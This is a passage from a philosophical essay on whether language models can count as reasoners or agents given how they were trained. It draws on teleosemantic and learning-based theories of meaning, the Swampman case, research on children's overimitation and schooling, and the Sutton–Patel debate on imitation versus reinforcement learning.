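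Philosophers of mind use the same idea to explain how a thought can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it is never mistaken. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that theories of meaning appeal to history partly to account for error. Evolution kept some neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges, so detecting edges is what they are supposed to do. If one of them fires when no edge is present, it misrepresents the scene.

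Learning can play the same role as evolution. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that both processes preserve features because of their effects. Training a neural network keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also conclude that language model training satisfies the selection condition in theories like Millikan's.

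Suppose pretraining leaves a network with a mechanism that multiplies. Training kept the mechanism because it helped predict the next word, and it helped because authors mostly multiply correctly. Its function is therefore prediction. If the correct product is 408 but an author wrote 398, the mechanism fails at that function when it produces 408. After outcome training, the mechanism also exists because attempts that used it ended in the right answer, and by that standard 408 is correct whatever the author wrote.

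This may underestimate the base model, because one function can serve another. The heart pumps in order to circulate oxygen, and a mechanism in the model might multiply in order to predict text. If so, the base model already contains something whose function is to multiply, and outcome training adds a second reason to attribute that function to it.

Fred Dretske's theory asks when the meaning of an inner state explains what an animal does. Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to cause pecking. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B is an action if:

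1. internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
3. it learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

The third condition makes the state's meaning relevant to explaining the behaviour. The bird's visual state causes pecking because it indicates red pellets, so Dretske can say that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition because an engineer connected its temperature sensor to the heating. Nor does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in high summer, because evolution made the connection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske hadn't explained why learning should count when evolution and design don't.

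Butlin shows that a neural network can easily meet Dretske's conditions. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it by showing it labelled images and adjusting its weights to make the correct label more likely. Training produced internal patterns correlated with pandas, for example, and connected them to the "panda" output because of that correlation. A base model should meet Dretske's conditions for the same reason. Dretske would have disagreed, since he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had earlier discussed learning in neural networks.

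One could still ask what the base model's states indicate. A state that makes it write "408" is correlated both with two numbers having the product 408 and with authors writing 408 after those numbers. Pretraining rewards the model for tracking what authors write, which differs from the product only when they make mistakes. Outcome training rewards the model for tracking the product itself, so a defender of Dretske has a much easier case to make after outcome training.

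### Learning what an output leads to

Butlin thinks a theory that counts AlexNet as an agent is too lenient, because AlexNet has no goals, only a function, as a heart does. He proposes that agents learn to produce outputs because of what those outputs lead to.

He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. AlexNet learns the correct output for each image, and its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. DQN never learns the correct move. It sees only the screen and the change in its score, and each move changes what it sees next. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

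error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and DQN had valued a move at 2, but the move earns nothing and leads to a situation worth 10. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so DQN raises its estimate of the move even though it scored no points. In this way, earlier moves get credit for the rewards they make possible.

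On Butlin's account, something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of learning that is sensitive to the consequences of its outputs and promotes a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes. Base models aren't agents on this view, because pretraining text is fixed in advance, so their outputs don't affect the input they get next.

He also considers a program trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner like DQN does. The copy makes the same moves, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. A move's usefulness explains why the original makes it, but explains the copy's behaviour only because it shaped the examples the copy learned from. This is the clearest case of the constitutive reading in the literature on machine learning. Butlin's argument applies directly to a base model, which learned from people who chose their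 steps because the steps worked, and equally to a model that learns by copying another model's reasoning traces.

Outcome training can make a step more common because of what it leads to, whereas pretraining teaches a model to write the step about as often as human authors do. Suppose that one author in ten starts working out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340", and that a pretrained model does so equally often. The model reaches 408 in 80% of these attempts, but in only 30% of those where it guesses straight away. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. Attempts that start with the step therefore get 0.45 more than average, and guesses get 0.05 less. A training method that compares attempts with the average will make the step more and more common, even though the step itself gets no reward.

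Butlin's theory doesn't settle the case quite so easily, though. He says that a program isn't generally an agent if it only learns which of several options pays best, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. One could describe outcome training this way, with the whole written attempt as a single choice. One could also treat each word as a choice, since each word becomes part of the text that the model reads before writing the next one. The mathematics doesn't favour either description, because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its words:

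log P(attempt) = Σ log P(word | question and earlier words)

Making the attempt more likely therefore means making its words more likely, each given the words before it. The word-by-word description seems better because the model writes one word at a time and reads its own words as it goes. However, Butlin counts a whole sentence as one output when he discusses translation programs. The problem disappears if the model can run code during training and read the results, because its outputs then cause inputs that it didn't write.

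Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy those of its own attempts that reached the right answer, is another hard case. It uses the ordinary copying loss, but it changes the weights in the same way as the simplest outcome training, which also learns only from successful attempts. If one produces agents, so does the other, and Butlin can't tell agents from mimics by whether they learned by copying. He would have to tell them apart by whether the examples they copied were their own successes, which is a rather thin basis for the distinction.

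On Butlin's account, if outcome training makes a model an agent, it does so gradually, as this learning comes to explain more of what the model does. The model would remain an agent after training ends, because its outputs would still result from that learning.

This is agency of a minimal sort, and a program that plays Atari games has it, though calling the program an agent doesn't by itself show this. According to *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers were already using the term in 1995, before deep learning, and their choice wasn't based on a finding that reinforcement learning produces agents. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, attributes something closer to acting for reasons only to reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead before acting. A language model appears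 to do this when it tries one route in its reasoning trace, drops it and takes another. Whether it does depends on whether the abandoned route affects what it does next.

### Whether a model's states are about anything

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the narrower question of whether a language model's internal states refer to anything in the world. On their account, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because that information was useful.

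Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model trained only on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text live in the world and were describing it. People learn about quarks and ancient cities at second hand too. In a summary they wrote after the argument was published in 2026, they accept that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on second-hand information.

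They rely mainly on later training for the second condition. When developers fine-tune a chatbot to give accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, and its internal states persist partly because the information they carry helps it answer correctly. In 2023 they emphasised training on people's ratings, which can reward false answers. Their argument is stronger for outcome training, where a program checks the answer.

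Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself to give a model states that are about something, especially in a formal domain such as a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of Othello moves, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to infer from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model plausibly has states that track the board because they help it predict moves, which is the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Arithmetic is just as formal as Othello, so even a base model may have states that are about numbers.

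Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that having internal states about the world is probably not enough for agency or understanding.

### Swampman

"Knowing One's Own Mind", Donald Davidson's 1987 paper, describes a strange consequence of theories that make history essential. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy papers. Davidson concluded that Swampman doesn't recognise anybody, because he has never met anyone. He also thought that Swampman means nothing by his words, and has no thoughts, because he never learned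 the words in a setting that would give them meaning.

Many philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion and used Swampman as a counterexample to theories that require a history. Swampman could find a mistake in a proof and correct it. It is hard to believe that he isn't reasoning when Davidson, doing the same thing with an identical brain, would have been.

Butlin accepts that Swampman isn't an agent when he first appears, citing Millikan among others. Dretske defended a similar verdict by imagining a freak event that assembles a duplicate of a Toyota, but with a fuel gauge whose needle doesn't move. He thought we couldn't call the gauge broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of measuring fuel.

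The car example is convincing about functions but less so about reasoning. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whoever calculates it, so we don't need Swampman's history to know that he would be wrong to write 398. A defender of the historical theories would reply that we need his history to explain why his marks are about numbers at all. This reply won't convince someone who thinks the marks are about numbers because of how Swampman uses them, and it is hard to settle the disagreement without assuming one side's theory of meaning.

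Other theories of agency don't mention history. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Swampman has this ability from the start, and a base model would also be an agent if it had it. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understands and answers a question about the capital of France. On views like these, a model's training can be evidence about what it can do, but can't disqualify it from being an agent.

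### Where a motive came from

Philosophers of free will also disagree about whether it matters how a person came to have their motives. Harry Frankfurt thought it didn't. On his account, a person acts freely and is responsible if they identify with the desires that move them, for example by wanting to be moved by them, regardless of how they came to have those desires or to identify with them. So he could not object that a language model's motives came from human text. He would ask whether the model has any attitude to its own motives, and neither pretraining nor outcome training is designed to give it one.

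Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), argues that an agent's past matters to whether the agent is autonomous. In his thought experiment, Ann and Beth are both philosophy professors, and Ann works much harder. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, fully endorses her new values. Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and control her own values.

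Mele's condition doesn't obviously count against pretraining. A network has random weights before pretraining, so there is nobody whose judgement the developers could bypass. Outcome training is more like what happened to Beth, because it changes the dispositions of a system that already has some. If a base model had values and could assess them, outcome training would be the more worrying stage on Mele's argument, which is the reverse of Butlin's verdict.

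John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), require a more positive kind of history. A responsible person must act from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and must have made that mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. People do this by coming to see themselves, based on evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame. Children normally come to see themselves this way as they grow up. Neither stage of training obviously includes anything like this process. A model may write that it takes responsibility, but people often write that, so the sentence is poor evidence that the model has done so.

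None of this helps someone who denies that language models reason. Beth's new work may be excellent philosophy, and Mele doesn't suggest that she has stopped reasoning. At most, the dispute supports the claim that a reasoner with the wrong past isn't autonomous or responsible.

### Can later training change the verdict?

The table gives the most plausible verdict of each main theory on whether a model meets its condition.

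| Theory | Condition | Base model | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant on the plaster cast | It can criticise and replace what it learned | Doubtful | More plausible where a program can check answers |
| Aristotle on grammar | It acts from its own knowledge | Yes, if it can solve new problems | The same |
| Millikan | Past effects gave its parts the right function | Its parts have the function of predicting text, perhaps by reasoning | They also have the function of getting answers right |
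| Dretske | Learning gave its states their role because of what they indicate | Probably | Yes |
| Butlin | It learned to produce outputs for what they lead to | No | Yes, if each word counts as an output |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training selected its states for the information they carry | Perhaps, in formal domains | Yes |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | It can model the outcomes of its actions | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its abilities |

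Theories that ignore history do not support the constitutive reading. Theories of selection and learning give it some support, but mainly against base models, and they also allow later training to change the conclusion. If a mechanism can acquire a function because it helped to predict text, it can acquire another because it helped to get answers right. Biology has many examples. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display before any animal flew with them, but they now have a function in flight. Millière and Buckner point out that fine-tuning optimises base models for new functions besides predicting the next word.

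To cover every language model, the objection from origins requires a theory in which a system with the wrong origins can never become an agent, just as a forged banknote can never become genuine. Selection theories don't imply this. On Butlin's view, even Swampman, who is not an agent at first, could become one by learning from what happens to him.

A Kantian can reply that outcome training also gives a model the wrong kind of history. Kant held that a rational being is autonomous, meaning subject to a law it gives itself. A model trained on outcomes pursues a goal its developers chose, so it is still directed from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, an artificial agent would count as a moral person in Kant's sense only if it necessarily saw itself as able to go beyond its instructions and as bound by universal standards it imposes on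 itself. It would also need a power of reason beyond logic and working out means to ends. The agents Butlin describes choose means to an end, so they could meet all of his conditions without meeting any of Kant's.

Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary. Engineers also tune the controllers that regulate machines, and he asks how training a language model differs if people judge success in both cases. Arithmetic allows a partial answer. Developers decide to reward correct products, but they don't decide which products are correct, and they can make mistakes in the answer key. The reward comes from outside the model, but it directs the model towards a standard that also applies to the developers. This answer doesn't work for matters of taste, or wherever the reward simply records what the developers prefer.

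The other reply is that children are also under outside direction. Parents and teachers choose what to praise and punish long before a child can judge whether they are right, and nobody concludes that the adult's reasoning belongs to the parents. In his lectures on education, Kant said that people become human only through education, and he asked how a teacher can cultivate freedom by means of constraint. He did worry about rewards. A footnote to the *Groundwork* blames the failure of moral teaching on teachers who add every incentive they can find, when an upright act done without hope of advantage would impress even quite young children. But a reward in outcome training is a number that developers use to adjust the weights, and the model need not hope for it or even know about it.

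The Kantian can answer that education awakens a capacity for reason that the child already has, whereas training puts dispositions into a network that has no capacity to judge them. That may be true, but then the missing capacity disqualifies the model, and learning from human text or from other people's rewards would not disqualify a model that had it.

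## How people learn to reason, and how far the comparison holds

The comparison with children supports a general reply to the objection from origins, called the parity reply. People also learn to reason from other people. They copy long division from a teacher's board and learn how to argue from the adults around them. If learning by imitation made a language model's reasoning a mere copy, it would make ours a mere copy too. Our reasoning is genuine, so learning by imitation can't disqualify the model's.

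An objector can deny that people learn to reason by imitation, or accept it and say that people bring something to the copying that a language model lacks. Both are claims about human learning, so psychologists have evidence on them.

Humans have the same kind of history, so the reply is strongest against the constitutive reading, which holds that the wrong history rules out reasoning. It hardly affects the evidential reading, since a tutor who distrusts both a pupil with the answer sheet and a model that has read the answers already applies the same standard to both. It doesn't refute the limit reading either, because although humans have gone far beyond what their ancestors could teach them, they never had to do it by copying alone.

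### Children copy steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten ran the best-known experiment on human copying, reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005). They showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 nursery-school children in Scotland, aged three and four, how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the reward. The steps on top achieved nothing, because a barrier inside stopped the rod from reaching the reward. The experiment used an opaque box and a clear one, in which anyone could see the rod hit the barrier.

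Each chimpanzee and child watched three demonstrations before their first try, and all of them worked with both boxes. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole.

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

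A child who scored 75% put the rod into the useless hole three times for every time they used the hole that worked. The chimpanzees copied the useless steps only if they hadn't yet seen that the steps did nothing, while the children copied them either way. Horner and Whiten tried to rule out the possibility that the children were copying to please an adult. The experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary, then left the room while a camera behind some toys recorded them. But children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, and the children may have taken three identical demonstrations as a sign that every step was deliberate.

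Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, trained three- to five-year-olds to spot the pointless part of an adult's actions, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar objects whose workings were in plain view. They still copied the pointless steps, even after the adult told them to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children treat whatever an adult deliberately does to a new object as part of how the object works.

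Other results suggest that the children aren't confused about causes. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that 62% of the children copied a needless step at least once and that older children did so more, although the children who copied the step rated it as sillier. Adults copy needless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. A wish to please an experimenter can't be the whole explanation, because most of the adults and children in *Social Learning in the Real-World* copied every needless step, and they were zoo visitors who didn't know they were in an experiment.

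Overimitation isn't peculiar to Western cities either. *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition* reports it both in a large industrial city and in remote communities in southern Africa. But *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* warns that its cause is hard to identify because researchers have used such different tasks and scoring methods.

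Why children copy unnecessary steps matters to the parity reply. If Lyons and colleagues are right, children learn how things work by copying more than they understand, which would support the reply. But a child who copies a step while thinking it silly has already judged that the step does nothing, and that judgement must have come from something other than the copying.

Even infants don't copy everything. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads, but only 21% did when she was holding a blanket around herself, and the rest mostly used their hands. The usual interpretation is that the infants considered why she had used her head, and copied her only when she seemed to have chosen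 to use it.

Pretraining does not filter what a model learns to reproduce in this way. The loss on a word is computed the same way whether the author chose the word for a reason or mistyped it. A network that can work out what an author is trying to do will still predict the author's words better, so pretraining may teach a model something about aims. But the model learns to use this knowledge to reproduce the text more exactly, whereas the infants used it to decide what to leave out.

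### Learning to imitate

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in a 2018 book, reviewed by Gerrans (2023) in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, that imitation is itself something people learn. To copy someone's facial expression, you have to match what you see on their face to what you feel in your own. Psychologists call this difficulty the correspondence problem. Many of them believed that evolution had solved it, because newborns seemed to stick out their tongues in reply to adults who did so.

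Heyes answers that the most thorough controlled study found no imitation in infants. Infants stick out their tongues when they are excited, and a nearby face with its tongue out excites them. She and her colleagues also reasoned that if people had an inborn template for imitation, they should find it easier to link the sight of a movement with making the same movement than with making a different one. They found no significant difference. Heyes concludes that people learn to imitate by ordinary association, the process by which a dog learns that a bell means food.

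Her model for this is reading. Fluent readers have specialised brain circuits for it that no gene specifies. General learning processes build these circuits from lessons that other people designed, and nobody says that an adult who learned to read this way is only copying a reader. This supports the parity reply, and Gerrans notes that language models are also general statistical learners with no built-in machinery for grammar.

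A language model has a much easier task than Heyes's infant, though. It never faces the correspondence problem, because the example and the copy are both strings of words. Gerrans adds that most of what we loosely call learning by imitation requires learners to adjust their attempts toward a goal, follow spoken instructions and understand what the teacher intends. He points out that we can't all learn to dance just by watching pop videos.

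### What school adds

People also seem to learn strict deduction from other people, and quite late. Strict deduction means drawing conclusions from stated premises whatever one believes about them. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria questioned villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. His book *Cognitive Development* (English edition 1976) includes this problem: in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white; Novaya Zemlya is in the far north; what colour are the bears there? Unschooled farmers often declined to answer, saying that they had never been there or that he should ask someone who had. Villagers with only a year or two of schooling had little trouble with such questions.

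Sylvia Scribner, an American psychologist, described similar replies from Liberia in *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977). In one problem, all Kpelle men are rice farmers and Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. A Kpelle villager wouldn't say whether Smith was a Kpelle man, because he had never met Smith. Scribner pointed out that the reply contains a valid inference. The villager can answer only questions about people he knows, he doesn't know Mr Smith, and so he can't answer. He declined to use the premises in the problem and reasoned from his own.

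People usually learn to read in school, so it's hard to tell whether literacy or schooling changes how they reason. Scribner and Michael Cole separated the two in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), a study of the Vai people of Liberia. Some Vai learn the Vai script from friends and relatives outside school, and others learn English in school. Reading the Vai script helped people with tasks similar to the ways they used it, such as letter-writing, but didn't improve their performance on logical problems. Schooling did, and its clearest effect was on how people explained their answers.

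School probably doesn't create the ability to infer. In *The Effect of Make-Believe Play on Deductive Reasoning*, Dias and Harris (1988) found that children of four to six could reason from a premise such as "all cats bark" if the experimenter presented it as make-believe. Similarly, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) found that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the researchers set those premises on another planet. At school, people seem to learn the practice of answering from the premises alone, even when they doubt them.

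In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces deduction to a kind of conversation between two people, whom she calls Prover and Skeptic. Prover wants to establish a conclusion. Skeptic grants the premises for the sake of argument, asks why each step follows and looks for counterexamples. A valid argument must have no counterexamples because Skeptic would otherwise find one, and proofs proceed in small steps so that Skeptic can follow them. On this account, someone who reasons alone has learned to play both parts by having such conversations with others or watching them.

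So the parity reply has its best support in formal reasoning, which is also where language models are strongest. But pretraining only partly matches how a pupil learns. A pupil at the blackboard has their own steps challenged, whereas a base model learns from transcripts of such exchanges to produce Skeptic's objections where people tend to write them, which may not be where the argument fails. Outcome training adds a crude version of Skeptic's role by checking only the final answer. When the task is a formal proof that a program verifies line by line, the steps are checked too, and the model is much closer to the pupil's position.

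### From conforming to a rule to following one

A pupil who has copied the moves of reasoning still has to learn to make them for a reason. Wilfrid Sellars worked on this problem for two decades, beginning with "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). He saw a regress in the idea that speaking a language means obeying its rules. To obey a rule you must understand it, and to understand it you need a language in which to state it. That language has its own rules, so nobody could ever learn a first language.

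A child who conforms to the rules of a language only by accident isn't speaking it. Sellars argues that a person's behaviour can fit a pattern *because of* the pattern before the person has any idea of it. He compares this to the dance a bee uses to tell its hive where nectar is. No bee intends the whole dance, but bees make each turn because dances of that form helped earlier hives survive.

Adults do this job for children. Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do, which only a being with the relevant concepts can follow, from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, and the duty to make sure it does falls on the person who looks after it. Likewise, a small child ought to say "red" when looking at a tomato, and the child's speech comes to conform to this rule because the parents do their duty by praising and correcting the child.

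Parents shape three kinds of connection in this way: from things to words (seeing a tomato and saying "red"), from words to other words ("red" to "coloured"), which include inferences, and from words to acts (saying "I'll get up now" and getting up). Eventually the child can say why a word applies, object when others misuse it and correct their own mistakes. At that point the child can train someone else and follows the rules in the full sense. For Sellars, everyone begins by being shaped by others, and this becomes a defect only in someone who never gets any further. Kant criticises the student he calls a plaster cast for the same reason.

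A base model resembles Sellars's trainee in that it writes "so Socrates is mortal" in the right place because the people it learned from were following a rule. But pretraining shapes only the connections from words to other words. It also lacks the correction a parent gives a child, since it rewards the model for reproducing the mistakes in its training text. Outcome training is closer to what a parent does, because the developers apply a rule of arithmetic that they understand to a system that may not understand it. If the model can also use a tool or run a program, it has some connections from words to acts and back.

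It is hard to say whether models reach Sellars's last stage. They can find errors in other people's solutions and sometimes in their own, and it is natural to call this criticism. For Sellars, it would count only if it governed what the model did next, so that a model that wrote "that step is wrong" then stopped relying on the step. A model can do this within a single trace. But while a child usually remembers a correction the next day, most deployed models don't learn from use, so a correction made in one conversation has no effect on the next.

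### Do children imitate at all?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, rejects the parity reply because he doesn't think children learn by imitation. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, argued that they do.

Sutton argues that training shows language models a situation and what a person did in it, with the suggestion that they should do the same. He denies that this gives them a model of the world, since they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objects that predicting the next word and adjusting after a surprise looks like learning to predict what will happen. Sutton answers that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it, and that an unexpected response doesn't lead the model to change.

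Patel suggests that imitation gives a model a sensible starting point, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton replies that a starting point is a first guess at the truth, and here "there's no ground truth." In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, but nothing in a language model's set-up defines what it should have said. Sutton thinks having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because the predictions don't influence the words that arrive.

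Patel points out that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argues that they surely had the goal of solving the problems. "The math problems are different", Sutton replies, because people have to learn about the physical world by seeing the consequences of what they do, whereas mathematics is more like computation or planning. He allows that a model doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that its training in some way gives it that goal.

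This is a large concession on whether models reason, because much of the reasoning in dispute is mathematical. Sutton grants that mathematical reasoning has both things he found missing elsewhere, a goal and a standard of correctness. His complaint still applies to base models, and to any model on questions whose answers can only be checked against the world.

He concedes much less about children. When Patel says that children begin by imitating, Sutton answers, "No, of course not." Infants wave their hands and move their eyes, and nobody gives them examples of which muscles to move. He says the basic processes of animal learning are prediction and trial and error, not imitation. He says school comes late and is the exception, and that "squirrels don't go to school". He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would almost understand human intelligence, with language a thin veneer on top.

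Patel replies with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Over generations a culture finds a method that works, and newcomers have to copy it from their elders before they can improve on it. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives a clearer example. Some varieties of cassava, a root crop, release cyanide, and peoples of the Colombian Amazon make them safe by scraping, grating and washing the roots, then leaving the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so most of this work looks pointless. But anyone who skipped it would slowly poison their family over years without discovering why. A child who copies every step therefore does better than a clever one who drops those that seem unnecessary.

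Sutton says he sees it the same way, but that it is still a small addition to trial-and-error learning. The two therefore disagree mainly about which part of human intelligence matters. If the part that matters is what we share with squirrels, imitation is marginal. But the parity reply is about skills squirrels don't have, such as deduction and long division, so it needs to hold only for what Sutton calls the veneer.

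Sutton's claim about animals is also too strong. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes experiments in which researchers taught apes to copy a set of gestures on request. The apes then copied new gestures too, though less faithfully than children do. In another case, a young chimpanzee with no nut or hammer made nut-cracking movements while watching an older one crack nuts. Heyes gives Sutton some support because she agrees that imitation isn't a basic process, but she thinks people build it out of basic processes and then learn a great deal through it.

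Patel returned to the argument in October 2025 in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He concedes that nothing in machine learning exactly matches how people learn from their culture, since children don't predict the next word or chase a single numerical reward. His main claim is that imitation and reinforcement learning aren't really different in kind. He says that predicting a word is reinforcement learning with an episode one word long, in which the model guesses and is rewarded according to how good the guess was.

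The mathematics bears him out up to a point. Suppose a model guesses the next word and gets a reward of 1 if the author wrote the same word. If p is the probability it gives to the author's word, its expected reward is p, and the adjustment that raises p fastest is

∇p = p ∇log p

Pretraining uses ∇log p, which points in the same direction. Over many passages, though, the two methods favor different answers. In the earlier example, 95 pages in 100 give 408 and five give 398. The guesser does best by always writing 408, for an average reward of 0.95. Matching the proportions in the text, as pretraining encourages, would earn only 0.905. But in both methods the author's word comes next, whatever the model guessed. Patel's equivalence therefore preserves the reward but leaves out the consequences of the model's guesses, which are what Sutton, like Butlin, cares about.

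Patel's better argument is that the starting point doesn't have to be knowledge of the world as long as it helps a model learn from the world later. He says nobody could have trained a model from scratch, by reward alone, to write working software or win at the Olympiad. He does think developers work in a different order from evolution, which produced agents that learn from reward and can choose to imitate. Developers first build a pure imitator, then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent with goals. He admits this may not work.

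### What a child has besides imitation

Patel's remark about order points to the objector's best reply, which is that children want things before they copy anyone. A baby is hungry, reaches for things and cries when it wants to be held. By the time children imitate an adult with a puzzle box, they want the sticker inside. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to that desire. But this difference concerns the purpose of the copying, and it leaves open whether a skill acquired by copying can be real.

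An example that Schwitzgebel and Pober use to separate language learning from mimicry shows another difference. An adult says "blicket", a made-up word, in the presence of a blicket, and a child repeats it. The child's word resembles the adult's and the adult is there to hear it, so the three roles that mimicry requires are filled. But they argue that it isn't mimicry, because the child says the word from an understanding that it refers to the new object. They say the same of Alex, a parrot who said "four corner paper" when he saw a square piece of paper. But a child who snatches up a pretend briefcase and announces that they're late for work is mimicking.

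The blicket case is convincing because the child can see the blicket. A child given only recordings of people talking about blickets would be in a base model's position. So the case counts against learning from words alone, not against imitation. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the speech it recorded. The network learned by association which words went with which scenes. When asked to match a word to one of four pictures, it was right about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It falls far short of a child, but the result suggests that developers can add sight of the object to a network that learns by association.

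The blicket case is also less informative about arithmetic. A child can't see the number 408, but they can lay out 17 rows of 24 beans and count them, which is a real advantage over a system that has only read about multiplication. A model could do the equivalent by running a program, or by doing the calculation a second way and comparing the results. Few people past primary school check a product with beans, so the advantage lies in having some way to check.

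Children also learn from far less language than models do. A child who hears 5 million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of ten, and a training text of 15 trillion words is 300,000 times as long. It's not clear what this difference shows, because the child also learns from sights, sounds and the results of their own actions, and has a brain shaped by evolution. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. On tests that included grammar, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Inefficient learning makes it more likely that a model has memorised a particular answer, but what the model did learn may still be a skill, just as a slow pupil can still learn arithmetic.

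Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) sharply contrast children with language models in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or the printing press, which passes on what people already know. Children do that too, but they also find things out. In one test, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round base. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The language models' scores ranged from under 10% to around 75%.

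Related experiments use a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Kosoy and colleagues let four-year-olds try the objects themselves, and the children quickly worked out which ones set it off and whether it took one or two together. The language models of the time often failed to find the right rule even when the researchers gave them the results of the children's trials.

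Those models are several generations old, and most current ones would probably pass the teapot test. Later work also complicates the contrast. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues tested newer models on a text version of the blicket task. The models did well when any one blicket could set off the machine and badly when it took two together. Adults make the same mistake because they have learned from experience that single causes are more common, and young children make it less. If the models got this bias from adults' writing, the result gives the limit reading some support, since they copied a weakness that is less common in children. But adults can reason despite this bias, so it doesn't show that the models can't.

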